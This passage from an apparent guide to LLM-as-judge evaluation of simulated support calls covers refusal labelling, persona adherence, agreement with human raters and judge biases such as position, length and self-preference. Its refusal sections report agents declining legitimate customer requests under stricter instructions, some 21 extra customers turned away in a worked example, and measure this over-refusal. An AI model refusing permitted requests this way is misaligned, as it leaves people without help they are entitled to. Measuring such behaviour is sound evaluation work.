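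The agent refuses completely in turn 2, refuses partly in turn 4 and doesn't refuse in turn 6. The customer ends up with six of her twelve bills, so the outcome is partial help. The verdict on the whole dialog depends on the question in the template.

| Question | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Does the agent decline a request at any point? | Yes, in turns 2 and 4 |
| Is the agent's last turn a refusal? | No |
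| Does the customer end the call with none of the bills? | No, she has six |
| Are any of the bills she first asked for still missing? | Yes, six |
| Did the agent refuse when it should have helped? | Unclear without the company's rules |

A template that asks only "Did the agent refuse?" leaves the judge to decide whether to count refusals at any point or only in the last turn, and it may decide differently from one call to the next. Suppose 10 of the 200 calls end in a complete refusal, 40 contain a refusal only before the last turn, and 150 contain none. A refusal rate of 25% would be correct if the judge counts refusals at any point, and 5% would be correct if it counts only those in the last turn.

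The verdict also depends on which request the judge compares the reply with. In an extreme example from PyRIT's documentation, the reply is a guacamole recipe. The judge labels it a refusal when given the user's question about renewable energy, which the recipe ignores, but "not a refusal" when given no request. In the call about the bills, turn 6 fully meets the request in turn 5 but only half of the request in turn 1.

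Existing tools make this choice differently. The evaluator in Strands Agents assesses only the most recent turn, so it would find no refusal at the end of this call. SDialog's ready-made judge decides whether the whole dialog contains a refusal. It could also count a customer turning down an upgrade as a refusal, so a team that cares only about the agent should name the speaker in its own template.

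Labelling every agent turn takes more work but is more useful. The team can count the calls with any refusal, find those in which the agent later gave in, and compare the last offer with the original request. It can also see how often customers have to ask twice, which a single verdict per call would not show.

The closest test on longer conversations is *LALM-as-a-Judge*, which used 24,000 multi-turn spoken dialogs, each with one socially unsafe turn. It measured how well six audio-language models detected that turn and whether its position in the dialog affected detection. But the task was to detect harmful speech in a single turn, which is easier to define than whether a later offer cancels an earlier refusal.

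### More refusals or better ones?

Even with accurate labels, a higher refusal rate could mean that the agent has become better at spotting requests it should decline, or simply that it declines more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth separate the two with signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study yes/no decisions. It needs two rates: H, the share of requests the agent should refuse and does, and F, the share it should accept but refuses. Its measure of how well the agent tells them apart is

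d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means that the agent refuses both kinds of request equally often.

Suppose 50 of the 200 callers ask for something the agent should refuse, such as a change to someone else's account. The team then gives the agent stricter instructions and runs the calls again.

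| | Rightly refused, of 50 | Wrongly refused, of 150 | All refusals | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 40 | 15 | 55 | 2.1 |
| Stricter instructions | 46 | 36 | 82 | 2.1 |

Refusals rise by almost half, but the agent is no better at telling bad requests from legitimate ones. It refuses six more bad requests and turns away 21 more customers it should have helped.

Gupta and Tanwisuth found much the same pattern in real models. All 13 refused more readily when their instructions emphasised refusing unsafe requests than when they emphasised answering directly, while differences in d′ were smaller and less consistent. They could calculate d′ because their benchmarks specify which requests are unsafe. The support team would need someone who knows the company's rules to mark which requests the agent should have declined, preferably before seeing how the agent responded.

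## Can a judge tell whether a speaker stayed in persona?

When a persona is specific, model judges and people usually agree on whether a speaker's words fit it. They often agree much less about tone and manner, where people also disagree with each other. A single verdict on the whole persona combines these judgements and doesn't show which attributes never came up in the conversation.

### Five attributes, one verdict

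SDialog's ready-made persona judge gives a single yes or no on whether a named speaker in the dialog fits a persona. Suppose the support team gives a simulated customer, Ruth, five attributes, and she calls to change her billing address.

| Attribute | Evidence in the call | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Retired nurse | "I was a nurse for forty years, I can spell my own street." | Supported |
| Short-tempered | "You've asked me that twice now." | Supported |
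| Has never used the internet | "I tried to do this on your website last night." | Contradicted |
| Lives alone | None | Not shown |
| Customer for 20 years | None | Not shown |

Whether Ruth stayed in persona depends on the rule. She fails if any contradiction counts as a failure. She probably passes if the judge scores the overall impression, because she makes a convincing irritable ex-nurse. If every attribute has to appear, she fails because she doesn't mention that she lives alone, though few people would while changing an address. As with refusals, the template has to state which rule applies.

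An attribute checklist gives each attribute its own label, as in the table, but the team still has to turn the labels into a score. Ruth's words support 2 of her 5 attributes (40%), or 2 of the 3 that came up (67%), and 4 of the 5 (80%) are not contradicted. The last percentage is inflated for customers who say very little, since someone who answers only "yes" and "no" contradicts almost nothing, so it helps to report how many attributes came up.

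Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, used checklists to study what happens when users tell a model to act as, say, a cardiologist or a data scientist. For each quality of interest, a model wrote three to seven yes/no questions suited to the task. The judge answered each question with yes, no or "not applicable" and had to quote its evidence. The software dropped the "not applicable" answers and converted the share of yes answers, p, to a scale from 1 to 5:

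score = 1 + 4p

If the judge marks Ruth's two missing attributes "not applicable", p is 2/3 and she scores 3.7. If it marks them "no", p is 2/5 and she scores 2.6. The template used by Ji and colleagues reserves "not applicable" for questions that don't apply, so a judge could reasonably choose either label for an attribute that never comes up. A separate "not shown" label removes this ambiguity.

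Checklists also make the results easier to act on. If 30 of Ruth's 50 calls contradict the attribute about the internet and almost none contradict the others, the team knows which line of the persona to rewrite. An overall judged rate of 40% in persona would not identify that line.

None of the three labels covers details that Ruth invents. If she mentions a grandson, her persona neither confirms nor contradicts this. Most invented details are harmless, and real callers volunteer them too, but if the same Ruth calls several times, the team should check that she doesn't mention a grandson in one call and have no family in the next.

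### Facts, style, personality and knowledge limits

"Retired nurse" is a fact that one sentence can support or contradict. "Short-tempered" is a personality trait that shows over several turns, so a single polite reply doesn't contradict it. Style is how Ruth talks, for example in short sentences or with old-fashioned words.

The template has to state Ruth's knowledge limits, which are the things she doesn't know and so shouldn't be able to say. For example, she shouldn't know that the agent has to verify her account before it opens the address form, even if the model playing her has read that rule in its instructions. A judge that sees only a list of her attributes has no basis for marking her down when she recites the procedure.

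Some rubrics separate a few of these. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. A judge model rated the replies from 1 to 5 on knowledge (whether they agreed with the character's background), in-character consistency (whether they avoided mentioning being a language model) and style. Style covered the character's personality and values as well as tone, so a low style score could mean that Ruth was too patient or that she used the wrong vocabulary.

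All three scores fell as the conversations went on, and they fell further when the user wanted help with ordinary tasks, such as planning a trip, than when the user interviewed the character about itself. The replies also became more like those of the same model without a persona. A support call is also about a task, but it is far shorter than 100 rounds, and the persona belongs to the customer asking for help. Scoring the early and late turns separately would still be sensible, because a single score for the whole call could hide that the simulated customer began in persona as Ruth but later sounded like a polite chatbot.

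A speaker can also sound right for a role without reflecting its perspective. Ji and colleagues scored register (whether the tone and terminology suit the task and audience) separately from persona embodiment (whether the response reflects the role's own perspective and experience). All eight models scored higher on register than on embodiment. GPT-5.4, for example, got 91 out of 100 for register and 68 for embodiment. The register scores are less trustworthy, since people and the judge often disagreed about them.

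### Telling one character from another

A judge that can't tell Ruth from other customers seems unlikely to know whether a model is playing her well. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make this argument and test it in *PersonaEval*. They regard identifying the speaker as a precondition for judging role-play, because a judge that attributes words to the wrong character will also credit or blame that character for them.

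In their test, a model is given two turns of dialogue and told who speaks first. It must pick the second speaker from four candidates, using a profile of each. It assigns each candidate a probability, with the four adding up to 1, and the candidate with the highest probability counts as its answer.

The dialogue comes from human sources: 26,208 excerpts from 771 English novels, 1,658 from Chinese screenplays, and 699 from videos in which experts explain a subject to people at five levels, from a child to a fellow expert. In the video excerpts, the model must identify the listener's level. For the novels and screenplays, Zhou and colleagues chose wrong candidates whose profiles resembled the right one. They also discarded very short replies and any excerpt for which the model Qwen-max gave the right answer a probability above 50%. That left 28,565 of more than 110,000 excerpts.

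| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.2% |
| GPT-4o | 40.9% |
| 20 people, on 50 selected excerpts | 90.8% |

GPT-4.1, the model that judged SDialog's support calls, was right in three cases out of five, compared with about 25% for guessing.

In one excerpt, Harry Potter thinks, "Why doesn't Ron understand how important this is?" and complains about someone he suspects of plotting. The unknown speaker replies that Harry is getting obsessed with Malfoy. The speaker is Ron, but a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Hermione a probability of 0.75 and Ron 0.10, partly because the reply's measured tone didn't suit Ron's usual manner. A persona judge that reasons like this might fail Ruth over one calm sentence and overlook what she says.

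The 68.8% and 90.8% scores are not directly comparable, because the people saw only 50 excerpts, all of which DeepSeek-R1 had answered confidently and wrongly. Zhou and colleagues consider this choice conservative and expect people would have done even better on a random sample, which is plausible. But the models were scored on a collection that leaves out what Qwen-max found easy, so their scores would probably be higher on ordinary dialogue. The material also has some faults, such as a printed example that marks Tywin Lannister as the correct speaker when the explanation beside it supports Tyrion.

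The newest models in the test date from mid-2025, so its results are weak evidence about the best judges of late 2026. Stronger models generally did better, and training in reasoning seemed to help. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, was right 54.0% of the time, compared with 37.7% for Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model of the same size. Fine-tuning on role-play data made two ByteDance models worse at the task. Adding up to five worked examples to the prompt improved the two models that Zhou and colleagues tried it on, but taking a majority vote over repeated answers made almost no difference.

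The precondition argument applies only partly to a support call. SDialog prints the speaker's name before every turn, so its judge never has to work out who is talking. The argument is strongest for manner, because a judge that can't tell Ron's way of speaking from Hermione's would probably accept her lines as a good imitation of him. It is weaker for facts, because a judge needs no sense of character to notice that a woman who has never used the internet mentions a website.

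*PersonaEval* also doesn't involve rating a performance, so a judge could pass the test and still score role-play badly. Checking how well a judge scores role-play requires comparing its scores with people's.

### Agreement with people

Three other studies from 2026 made such comparisons:

- Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Memory to Behavior*, had models imitate influencers on a Taiwanese investment forum by replying to their followers. The judge, GPT-4.1, listed the flaws in each reply and had the influencer's real reply for reference.
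- Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Facts to Insights*, tested whether characters interpret long conversation histories from their own point of view, with GPT-5.1 as the judge.
- Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, gave models a rule early in a conversation and checked whether they still followed it several turns later. Some of the rules set a role or persona. GPT-5.4 was the judge.

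The table sets their results beside those of the two studies already described.

| Study | What the judge and the people rated | Judge and people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | Which of two answers suits the character better | Kappa 0.44 | Only one rater |
| Ji and colleagues | Persona embodiment | Kappa 0.77 to 0.83 | Kappa 0.62 for all criteria together |
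| Ji and colleagues | Register | Kappa 0.36 to 0.54 | Weak |
| Ji and colleagues | Consistency of style across turns | Kappa 0.06 to 0.51 | Weak |
| Peng and colleagues | How well a reply imitates an influencer | Correlation 0.56 | Weighted kappa 0.36 to 0.51 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Four qualities of a reply, including consistency with the character | Correlation 0.82 and 0.84 | Correlation 0.88 |
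| Zhu and Yuan | Whether a reply follows a role or persona rule | Kappa 0.91 | Kappa 0.87 |

Some of the best figures in these studies come from tasks that don't test personas. In *Persistent Personas?*, one of the researchers rated 250 items, 50 for each of five tasks, and the kappas for agreement with the judge ranged from 0.12 to 0.96. The highest was for detecting refusals. The lowest was for choosing the better answer to a general instruction, where the judge had to pick one even though both answers were often equally good or equally bad. Only one task, which used questions about the character's own life and expertise, concerned role-play, and its kappa was 0.44.

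Luz de Araujo and colleagues report no kappa for the 1-to-5 ratings of persona fidelity. The judge and the human gave the same score 64% of the time and were within one point 94% of the time. The second figure is easy to reach on a five-point scale, because a judge that gave every reply a 4 would be within one point of every human score of 3, 4 or 5.

In the study by Ji and colleagues, three people and the judge answered the same checklist questions on 100 pairs of responses. The judge's overall kappa with each person was between 0.60 and 0.70, about the same as the 0.62 between people. But most of the criteria concerned the quality of the work, such as accuracy and expert depth. The table gives the figures for the persona criteria, and some are higher than the overall figure and some are lower.

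Similarly, the correlations of 0.82 and 0.84 cover information richness, logical quality and conversational attractiveness as well as consistency with the character. A judge could match people closely on the other three and less closely on consistency. Zhang and colleagues also report more than 99% agreement between GPT-5.1 and a second judge, Gemini 3 Pro. Comparing only the judges' average scores, such as 4.37 and 4.39 for character consistency, gives the same percentage. The averages could be this close even if the judges disagreed about many individual replies.

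The remaining differences depend partly on how much guidance the raters had. They could judge embodiment by comparing the response with an assigned role, but they had to rely more on their own judgment to decide whether a style stayed consistent. On style consistency, the judge's kappa was 0.51 with one rater and 0.06 with another. The judge's errors can't fully explain the low figures, because no judge can agree closely with three people who disagree among themselves.

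An explicit rule gives raters even more guidance, which may be why Zhu and Yuan found the highest agreement. They also compared the judge with a human consensus, in which a third person settled disagreements between two others, and this removes some of the noise in individual ratings. Their kappa of 0.91 for role and persona rules comes from only 40 replies, so the judge and the consensus differed on one or two of them. When a model kept up its persona only in part, the judge tended to be slightly stricter than people.

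The influencer study fits this pattern less well. Its judge's scores correlated most strongly with human scores on speaking style (0.58), less on factual memory (0.35), and least on reactions, such as how the influencer would respond to praise or hostility (0.29). The low correlation for memory may be partly a statistical effect, because every method averaged above 90 out of 100 and correlations tend to be low when nearly all the scores are alike.

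The three human raters agreed with each other about as well on reactions as on style, so the judge seems to have missed something about reactions that people could see. This matters for simulated customers because a persona such as "short-tempered" mostly describes how someone reacts.

Finding good human raters was difficult too. Peng and colleagues recruited nine people who had worked with the influencer for years and asked them to rank three replies, one of them the influencer's real reply, by how much they resembled the influencer's own. They excluded anyone who ranked the real reply last more than 30% of the time, which left only three people. Guessing would put it last about a third of the time, so most of these colleagues did little or no better than chance. If people who know the speaker struggle this much with short replies, the judge's moderate correlation of 0.56 may be a reasonable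 result. The judge's rank correlation with the same human ratings was 0.53, compared with −0.01 for BLEU, which measures word overlap.

A single agreement figure for "persona" would hide most of this from the support team. The team should calculate separate figures for facts, style, personality and knowledge limits, and it may well find that it can automate the scoring of facts but not of style.

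### Interviewing the simulated speaker

A judge can assess only the persona attributes that come up in a dialog, but a team can ask questions that elicit the others. PersonaGym, a 2024 benchmark, generates questions to suit each persona and has language models score the answers. Like other benchmarks of its generation, it mainly tests whether a model behaves like its assigned identity.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues extended the idea to long conversations. They cut each conversation off at ten evenly spaced points, from before the first round to the end, and asked the model the same test questions at each point, including 44 from a personality interview. As the conversations grew longer, the answers matched the character's known personality less well and came closer to the answers the model gave without a persona.

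The support team could pause Ruth's call after turns 2, 10 and 20 and ask her whether she has ever used the company's website. It would ask in a separate copy of the conversation so that the question doesn't affect the rest of the call. The team knows the right answer, so scoring her reply is much easier than judging a whole transcript.

But Ruth could give the right answer and still mention the website in her next turn. Zhu and Yuan tested for this by making two copies of each conversation, then asking the model to restate its rule in one and giving it the next task in the other. In 88.6% of the failures, the model could state the rule but didn't follow it. One unusually unreliable model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, accounted for many of the failures, but the share was still 84.4% without it. These figures cover all kinds of rules, including ones about format and numbers, so the share for personas alone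 may differ. An interview can show that Ruth has lost an attribute, but the team has to check the call itself to see whether she acts on the ones she remembers.

### When a persona is too obvious

If the team rewards simulated customers for every attribute they support, Ruth might open her next call with "As a retired nurse who lives alone and has never used the internet, I'd like to change my billing address." She would support three attributes and contradict none, but no real caller talks like that, so the call would score well on persona adherence and badly on realism.

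Eval4Sim, a framework for evaluating persona simulations, deals with this conflict by comparing simulated conversations with human ones. People reveal only so much about themselves when they talk, so if a speaker's traits are much easier to recover from the simulated conversations than from the human ones, the simulation is overdoing the persona. The aim is to match the human level, whereas a checklist score always improves as more attributes appear.

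The team could apply this principle with a matching test like the one in *PersonaEval*. It would take real calls from customers whose details it knows, remove the names, and have a judge match each call to one of four customer profiles. It would then repeat the test with simulated calls. Suppose the judge matches 40% of the real calls correctly, where guessing would give 25%. A score of 90% on the simulated calls would mean that the simulated customers reveal their personas much more than real customers do, while a score of 26% would mean that the personas barely show.

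As with realism scores, persona scores depend on which human conversations serve as the reference. Strangers getting to know each other mention their jobs and families far more often than people calling about a bill. A team that used the strangers' chats as its reference would push its simulated customers to tell the agent too much about themselves.

A strong persona can also interfere with a speaker's other instructions. When Ji and colleagues added a role to a request, the share of responses that met every explicit requirement, such as a word limit or a forbidden word, fell by 17 to 30 percentage points in all eight models. Those models were doing written tasks, but a simulated customer also has instructions beyond her persona. Ruth may have to withhold her customer number until the agent asks for it, because the call tests whether the agent asks. If the team strengthens her persona and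 she starts volunteering the number, her adherence score may rise even though the call no longer tests this.

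## Which biases move the scores?

A judge is biased when something other than the criterion pushes its scores in a consistent direction. Random mistakes mostly cancel out over 200 calls, but a judge that favours long calls will favour them however many it reads.

| Bias | What shifts the score | Where it applies | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Which dialog comes first in the prompt | Pairs only | Swap the two dialogs |
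| Length | Extra words | Single dialogs and pairs | Add text that can't change the right answer |
| Leniency | How easily the judge gives a yes or a high score | Single dialogs; mostly cancels in pairs | Give several judges the same dialogs |
| Self-preference | Whether the judge's own model, or a related one, wrote the text | Single dialogs and pairs | Compare several judges on several models' texts |
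| Language | The language of the dialog | Single dialogs and pairs | Plant the same errors in each language |
| Surface cues | Speaker labels, repeated sentences | Single dialogs and pairs | Change only the cue |

### Position bias in 21 judges

In spring 2026, Norman and colleagues had 21 models from nine providers make about 541,000 judgements on pairs of English answers. The pairs came from three benchmarks: MT-Bench (2,391 comparisons with expert preferences), JudgeBench (350 items with objectively correct verdicts) and RewardBench (2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer).

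They used three protocols. One compared a single verdict per pair with the benchmark's label. Another repeated each judgement three to five times in both orders, for most of the judges and on two of the benchmarks. The third showed every MT-Bench pair both ways round and recorded which position won and which answer was longer. In that protocol each answer comes first once, so an unbiased judge should choose the first position half the time:

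position bias = |share of wins for the first position − 0.5|

The table shows five of the judges. Agreement with itself is a coefficient for repeated runs on MT-Bench, where 1 means identical verdicts.

| Judge | Agreement with itself | Position bias | Verdicts that changed after a swap, MT-Bench | Verdicts that changed after a swap, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
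| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.955 | 0.053 | 7.8% | 18.1% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |

Qwen 3 8B gave the same verdict on repeated comparisons more often than any other judge, yet it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time. Norman and colleagues call this the consistency-bias paradox. A judge that always picked the first answer would have the highest possible consistency, 1, and the highest possible position bias, 0.5. The researchers advise checking that position bias is below 0.10 before trusting any judge whose consistency is above 0.95.

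Minimax M2.7, by contrast, has a small position bias, but almost one verdict in five changed when the answers were swapped, partly because of random variation between runs. Some changes favoured the first position and others the second, so they cancelled out in the average. A team should therefore report both the position bias and the share of verdicts that change after a swap.

Swapping the order usually mattered more on JudgeBench, which is harder. The median share of changed verdicts rose from 9% to 17%, although Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed fewer of theirs. Position probably matters most when a judge can't tell which item is better, which will often happen with two versions of the same simulated customer. As with the realism rankings, the remedy is to show the judge every pair in both orders.

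Averaging a judge's verdicts over both orders removes position bias, but it also turns every pair whose winner changes with the order into a tie, discarding any real preference the judge had. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four older open-weight model families picked a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the order was swapped. Independent guessing would reverse at most half, so order must have driven many of the verdicts.

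Norman and colleagues' results are a poor basis for picking a single best judge. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, a drop of 15 places (their abstract gives the largest shift as 14). This is partly because the judges' kappas on MT-Bench all lay between 0.38 and 0.51, so tiny differences could move a judge several places. On JudgeBench, the kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on all three benchmarks, according to the table of ranks.

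Their finding about raw agreement needs more caution. On MT-Bench, raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa, a gap they attribute to chance agreement. But if chance agreement is one third, as they assume, 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77, not the roughly 0.5 they report. Their raw figure leaves out pairs that people labelled as ties, and the kappa probably includes them, which would explain much of the gap.

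### Length

Longer answers give a judge more to praise, and a judge may treat length itself as a sign of quality. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges. They contrast this with work from 2023, where by their account the effect was 20% to 40% of the variance, and conclude that length bias is now a much smaller practical concern.

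That is encouraging, but it comes from one pairwise template and one benchmark, and most judges that reason by default ran with their reasoning switched off or limited. A raw correlation also can't show whether a longer answer won because it was long or because it was better. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) found in *Play Favorites* that judges gave longer answers higher scores, but that the link effectively disappeared after controlling for human scores. If longer answers are often better, even a fair judge should show some correlation, so values this close to zero are a little surprising.

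However, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length bias in three of four judges. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges' ratings of how verbose models were had a correlation of 0.87 with response length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. A judge that checks whether a simulated customer is "talkative" could similarly base its score on word count, while a person would also notice rambling or needless detail.

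Padding an answer with text that adds nothing isolates the effect of length. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) repeated sentences from a good answer and asked a judge to choose between the original and the padded copy. A small Qwen model preferred the padded copy in 3 of 40 English comparisons (7.5%) and 10 of 40 Hindi ones (25%).

The same idea works when a judge scores one call at a time. To test a refusal judge, the support team could add a few turns of small talk to some calls and run the judge again. Small talk can't change whether the agent refused, so the judged refusal rate should stay the same.

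### Leniency and self-preference

A lenient judge gives everything higher scores, which is easy to mistake for self-preference. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 model configurations on Chinese conversations of 12 to 76 turns. For most tasks, GPT-5.2, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro each checked the final reply against a list of specific requirements. The table shows two of these judges' scores out of 100.

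| Model tested | Score from Qwen 3.6 | Score from GPT-5.2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 22 | 63.8 | 59.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus, with reasoning | 60.6 | 58.2 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus, without reasoning | 48.4 | 42.9 | 5.5 |

Qwen 3.6 scored all 22 configurations higher than GPT-5.2 did, by 4.8 points on average, so its higher scores for both versions of its own family's model don't by themselves show favouritism. After subtracting that average difference, its score was 2.4 points lower than GPT-5.2's for the version with reasoning and only 0.7 points higher for the other.

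Leniency hardly changed the order of the models, and the judges' rankings correlated at 0.98 or higher. Leniency matters much more for a single figure, such as a judged rate. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 67.7 with GPT-5.2 as judge and 76.4 with Qwen 3.6.

Ability also needs a control, because a fair judge from a strong model family will still give that family's answers high scores. After controlling for leniency and ability, Ye and colleagues estimated that judges gave models from their own family an extra 0.4 points. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.24), since chance alone would produce one at least this large about a quarter of the time.

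Spiliopoulou and colleagues explain that early studies often lacked one of these controls. Some, including a 2024 study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, compared the scores a judge gave its own answers with those it gave other models' answers, so a judge would look biased if its own answers were better. Others compared a judge's scores for its own answers with human scores, so a judge that was lenient to every model would also look biased.

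Spiliopoulou and colleagues combined the two comparisons in a regression. Leaving out a term for the criterion, it is roughly

judge's score = leniency + b × human score + self-preference + family preference

Here b accounts for a judge spreading its scores more or less widely than people do. The self-preference term applies only when the judge's own model wrote the answer, and the family term only when a related model did. The fit used 5,364 answers from nine models, with each answer rated by three people. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers and those of related models, while Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The effects were small, around 0.02 where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1, but the best models' scores differed by about as little.

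Awuni and colleagues found, without relying on human scores, that judges from all four model families favored their own family's answers. They held the answers fixed and compared judges, checking, for example, whether Qwen's answers got more support from the Qwen judge than from the other three. The preference ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, with Qwen and Yi both at 7.6, and adding human verdicts for a subset of the pairs did not reduce it. An earlier measure, which compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, made Qwen look heavily biased (16 points) and Yi unbiased, but it mostly tracked which family wrote better answers (correlation 0.95).

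The judges may prefer text from their own model family partly because its wording is familiar. They assigned its tokens about twice the probability they assigned to tokens in other families' text, and adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated preference by 61%. This is only an association, and some preference remained after the adjustment.

Two studies from November 2026 also find the effect:

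- In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked answers to medical questions. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 places closer to first than the other judges' rankings would predict.
- *PRIMEAPE* (2026) measured how much more a judge favoured a related model than people did, then subtracted the same figure for six other judges. The result was positive for most pairs of judge and model.

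Reasoning doesn't seem to remove it. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) still found a slight self-preference in the reasoning model QwQ-32B.

By contrast, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) traced a raw gap in favour of the judges' own selections to differences in quality and to two of the ten judges, which gave inflated ratings and barely distinguished good selections from bad ones. On hard questions, a judge may also prefer its own wrong answer simply because it can't solve the problem. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge favours its own wrong answer with how often it favours an equally wrong one from a similar model.

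The type of question may explain some of the disagreement, although none of these studies tests this directly. The judges in *Hy-MultiTurn* checked specific requirements, which leaves little room for preference, while those in *Who Judges Matters* chose the better answer overall. Asking whether a call sounds real is closer to asking for an overall preference, so the 0.4-point result gives little reassurance about realism judges.

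### When one model plays the customer and judges the call

In SDialog's use case, GPT-4.1 both played the customers and judged the calls. The resulting bias was probably limited, because the agents that Burdisso and colleagues compared ran on another company's models and the judge's question was factual. All four agents faced the same customers and judge, so a shared bias would distort the comparison between agents less than their individual rates.

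The risk is greater when the judge scores the customer. If a judge scores familiar text higher, it may rate customers played by its own model as realistic because their wording is easy for it to predict. The model can also make the same mistake in both roles. If it portrays rudeness by saying "This is unacceptable" and then answering every question in order, it will play Ruth that way and, as judge, score her as rude, though a person who has worked on the support line might not.

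The simulated customer also affects what the agent does. If she volunteers her customer number, for example, the agent gets a lower verification rate whichever model is the judge. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, used Claude Opus 4.6 as both simulated user and judge for the multi-turn tasks in its main setting. Because the simulated user can affect the results too, the researchers checked them by giving both roles to another model and running all the dialogs again, rather than only having a new judge score the old transcripts. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent passed in all three attempts.

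| User and judge | Claude Opus 4.6 as agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro as agent | GPT-5.4 as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 65.8% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.2% | 57.9% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 34.2% | 47.4% |

Claude was the top-scoring agent in every row, and its lead over the runner-up was no larger when Claude also held the other two roles. *Claw-Eval* treats this as evidence against a bias towards Claude. But GPT-5.4 did relatively well as an agent when it held the other two roles itself, in the third row. It trailed Claude by 2.6 points there, compared with 7.9 in the first two rows, and it also overtook Gemini.

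The 2.6-point difference could easily be chance. Every figure in the table is a multiple of 1/38, which suggests that there were 38 tasks and that the difference is a single task. The fall in all three agents' scores is clearer, but the simulated user and the judge changed together, so we can't tell whether GPT-5.4 was a more difficult user or a stricter judge.

*Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), a conversation benchmark, checks its scores by changing only the judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro plays the user and is the main judge, and DeepSeek V4 Pro then replaces it as judge. This separates the judge's effect from the user's, but both models are also among the 17 that the benchmark tests, so each judge still scores its own replies.

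The support team could vary the customer model and the judge model separately. It would generate 200 calls with model A as the customer and 200 with model B, keeping the agent and personas the same, and have both models judge all 400. These realism rates are invented.

| Who played the customer | Accepted by judge A | Accepted by judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 82% | 74% |
| Model B | 70% | 72% |

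Judge A's acceptance rate is 12 percentage points higher for model A's calls than for model B's, while judge B's is only 2 points higher. Neither a generally lenient judge nor a generally better customer can explain the 10-point difference between these gaps.

The table can't show whether A is favouring its own customers or B is favouring its own. People could rate a sample from each row to find out. A third judge from an unrelated family would be cheaper, but it could make the same mistakes as the other judges.

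### Language

A judge may have been trained on far less text in some languages than in others, so it can miss errors in those languages that it would catch in English. KC tested this without human raters by damaging good answers, for example by cutting sentences or changing numbers. The judge should always choose the undamaged answer over the damaged one. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5 7B, with each pair of answers shown in both orders.

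| Language | Chose the undamaged answer | Same verdict in both orders | Combined reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | 63% | 0.700 |
| Hindi | 83.5% | 67% | 0.714 |
| Arabic | 77.0% | 64% | 0.695 |
| Swahili | 66.0% | 48% | 0.550 |

The combined score rises with accuracy and consistency and falls with position and length bias. It is 0.714 for Hindi and 0.550 for Swahili, a difference of about 16 points, or 23% of the Hindi score. KC reports this difference as 23 points. The difference in accuracy alone is 17.5 points, so the gap is already visible without the combined score.

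These results come from one small model, compressed to run on a laptop, and only ten original answers per language. The Swahili answers may simply have been harder to judge. The edits may also not be equally damaging across languages, since one removes capitalised words, and Hindi and Arabic have no capital letters. The results are a reason to test a judge in every language a team uses, but they don't show how well a current large model judges Swahili.

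The method is easy to apply to single calls. The team could take good calls in English and Hindi, add the same contradiction of the persona to each, and count how often the judge detects it.

### Speaker labels and repeated text

Formatting details can also raise a score. In a 2023 competition for systems that write teachers' replies, adding "teacher:" to the start of a reply improved its score on one automatic metric. Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025) tested a broader set of changes in *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*. They added speaker labels to good replies, scrambled their grammar, or replaced them with stock phrases or a copy of the previous turn, then checked whether the original still scored higher.

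The metrics, which included prompted language models such as GPT-4, are all now old. Adding labels to a reply or repeating text from the conversation sometimes raised its score, perhaps because repetition makes a reply look relevant. Metrics that agreed equally well with people could differ in how easily these changes inflated their scores. Weighting GPT-4's possible scores by their probabilities, instead of taking its score directly, slightly reduced agreement with people but made the scores harder to inflate.

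SDialog's judges always see speaker labels, so the support team could rename "Ruth" to "Speaker 2" in a copy of each call and compare the realism judge's scores for the two versions. The team could also have Ruth repeat the agent's last sentence before each answer. Few callers talk like that, so if her realism score rises, the overlap in wording is probably the cause.

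## Does the judge give the same answer twice?

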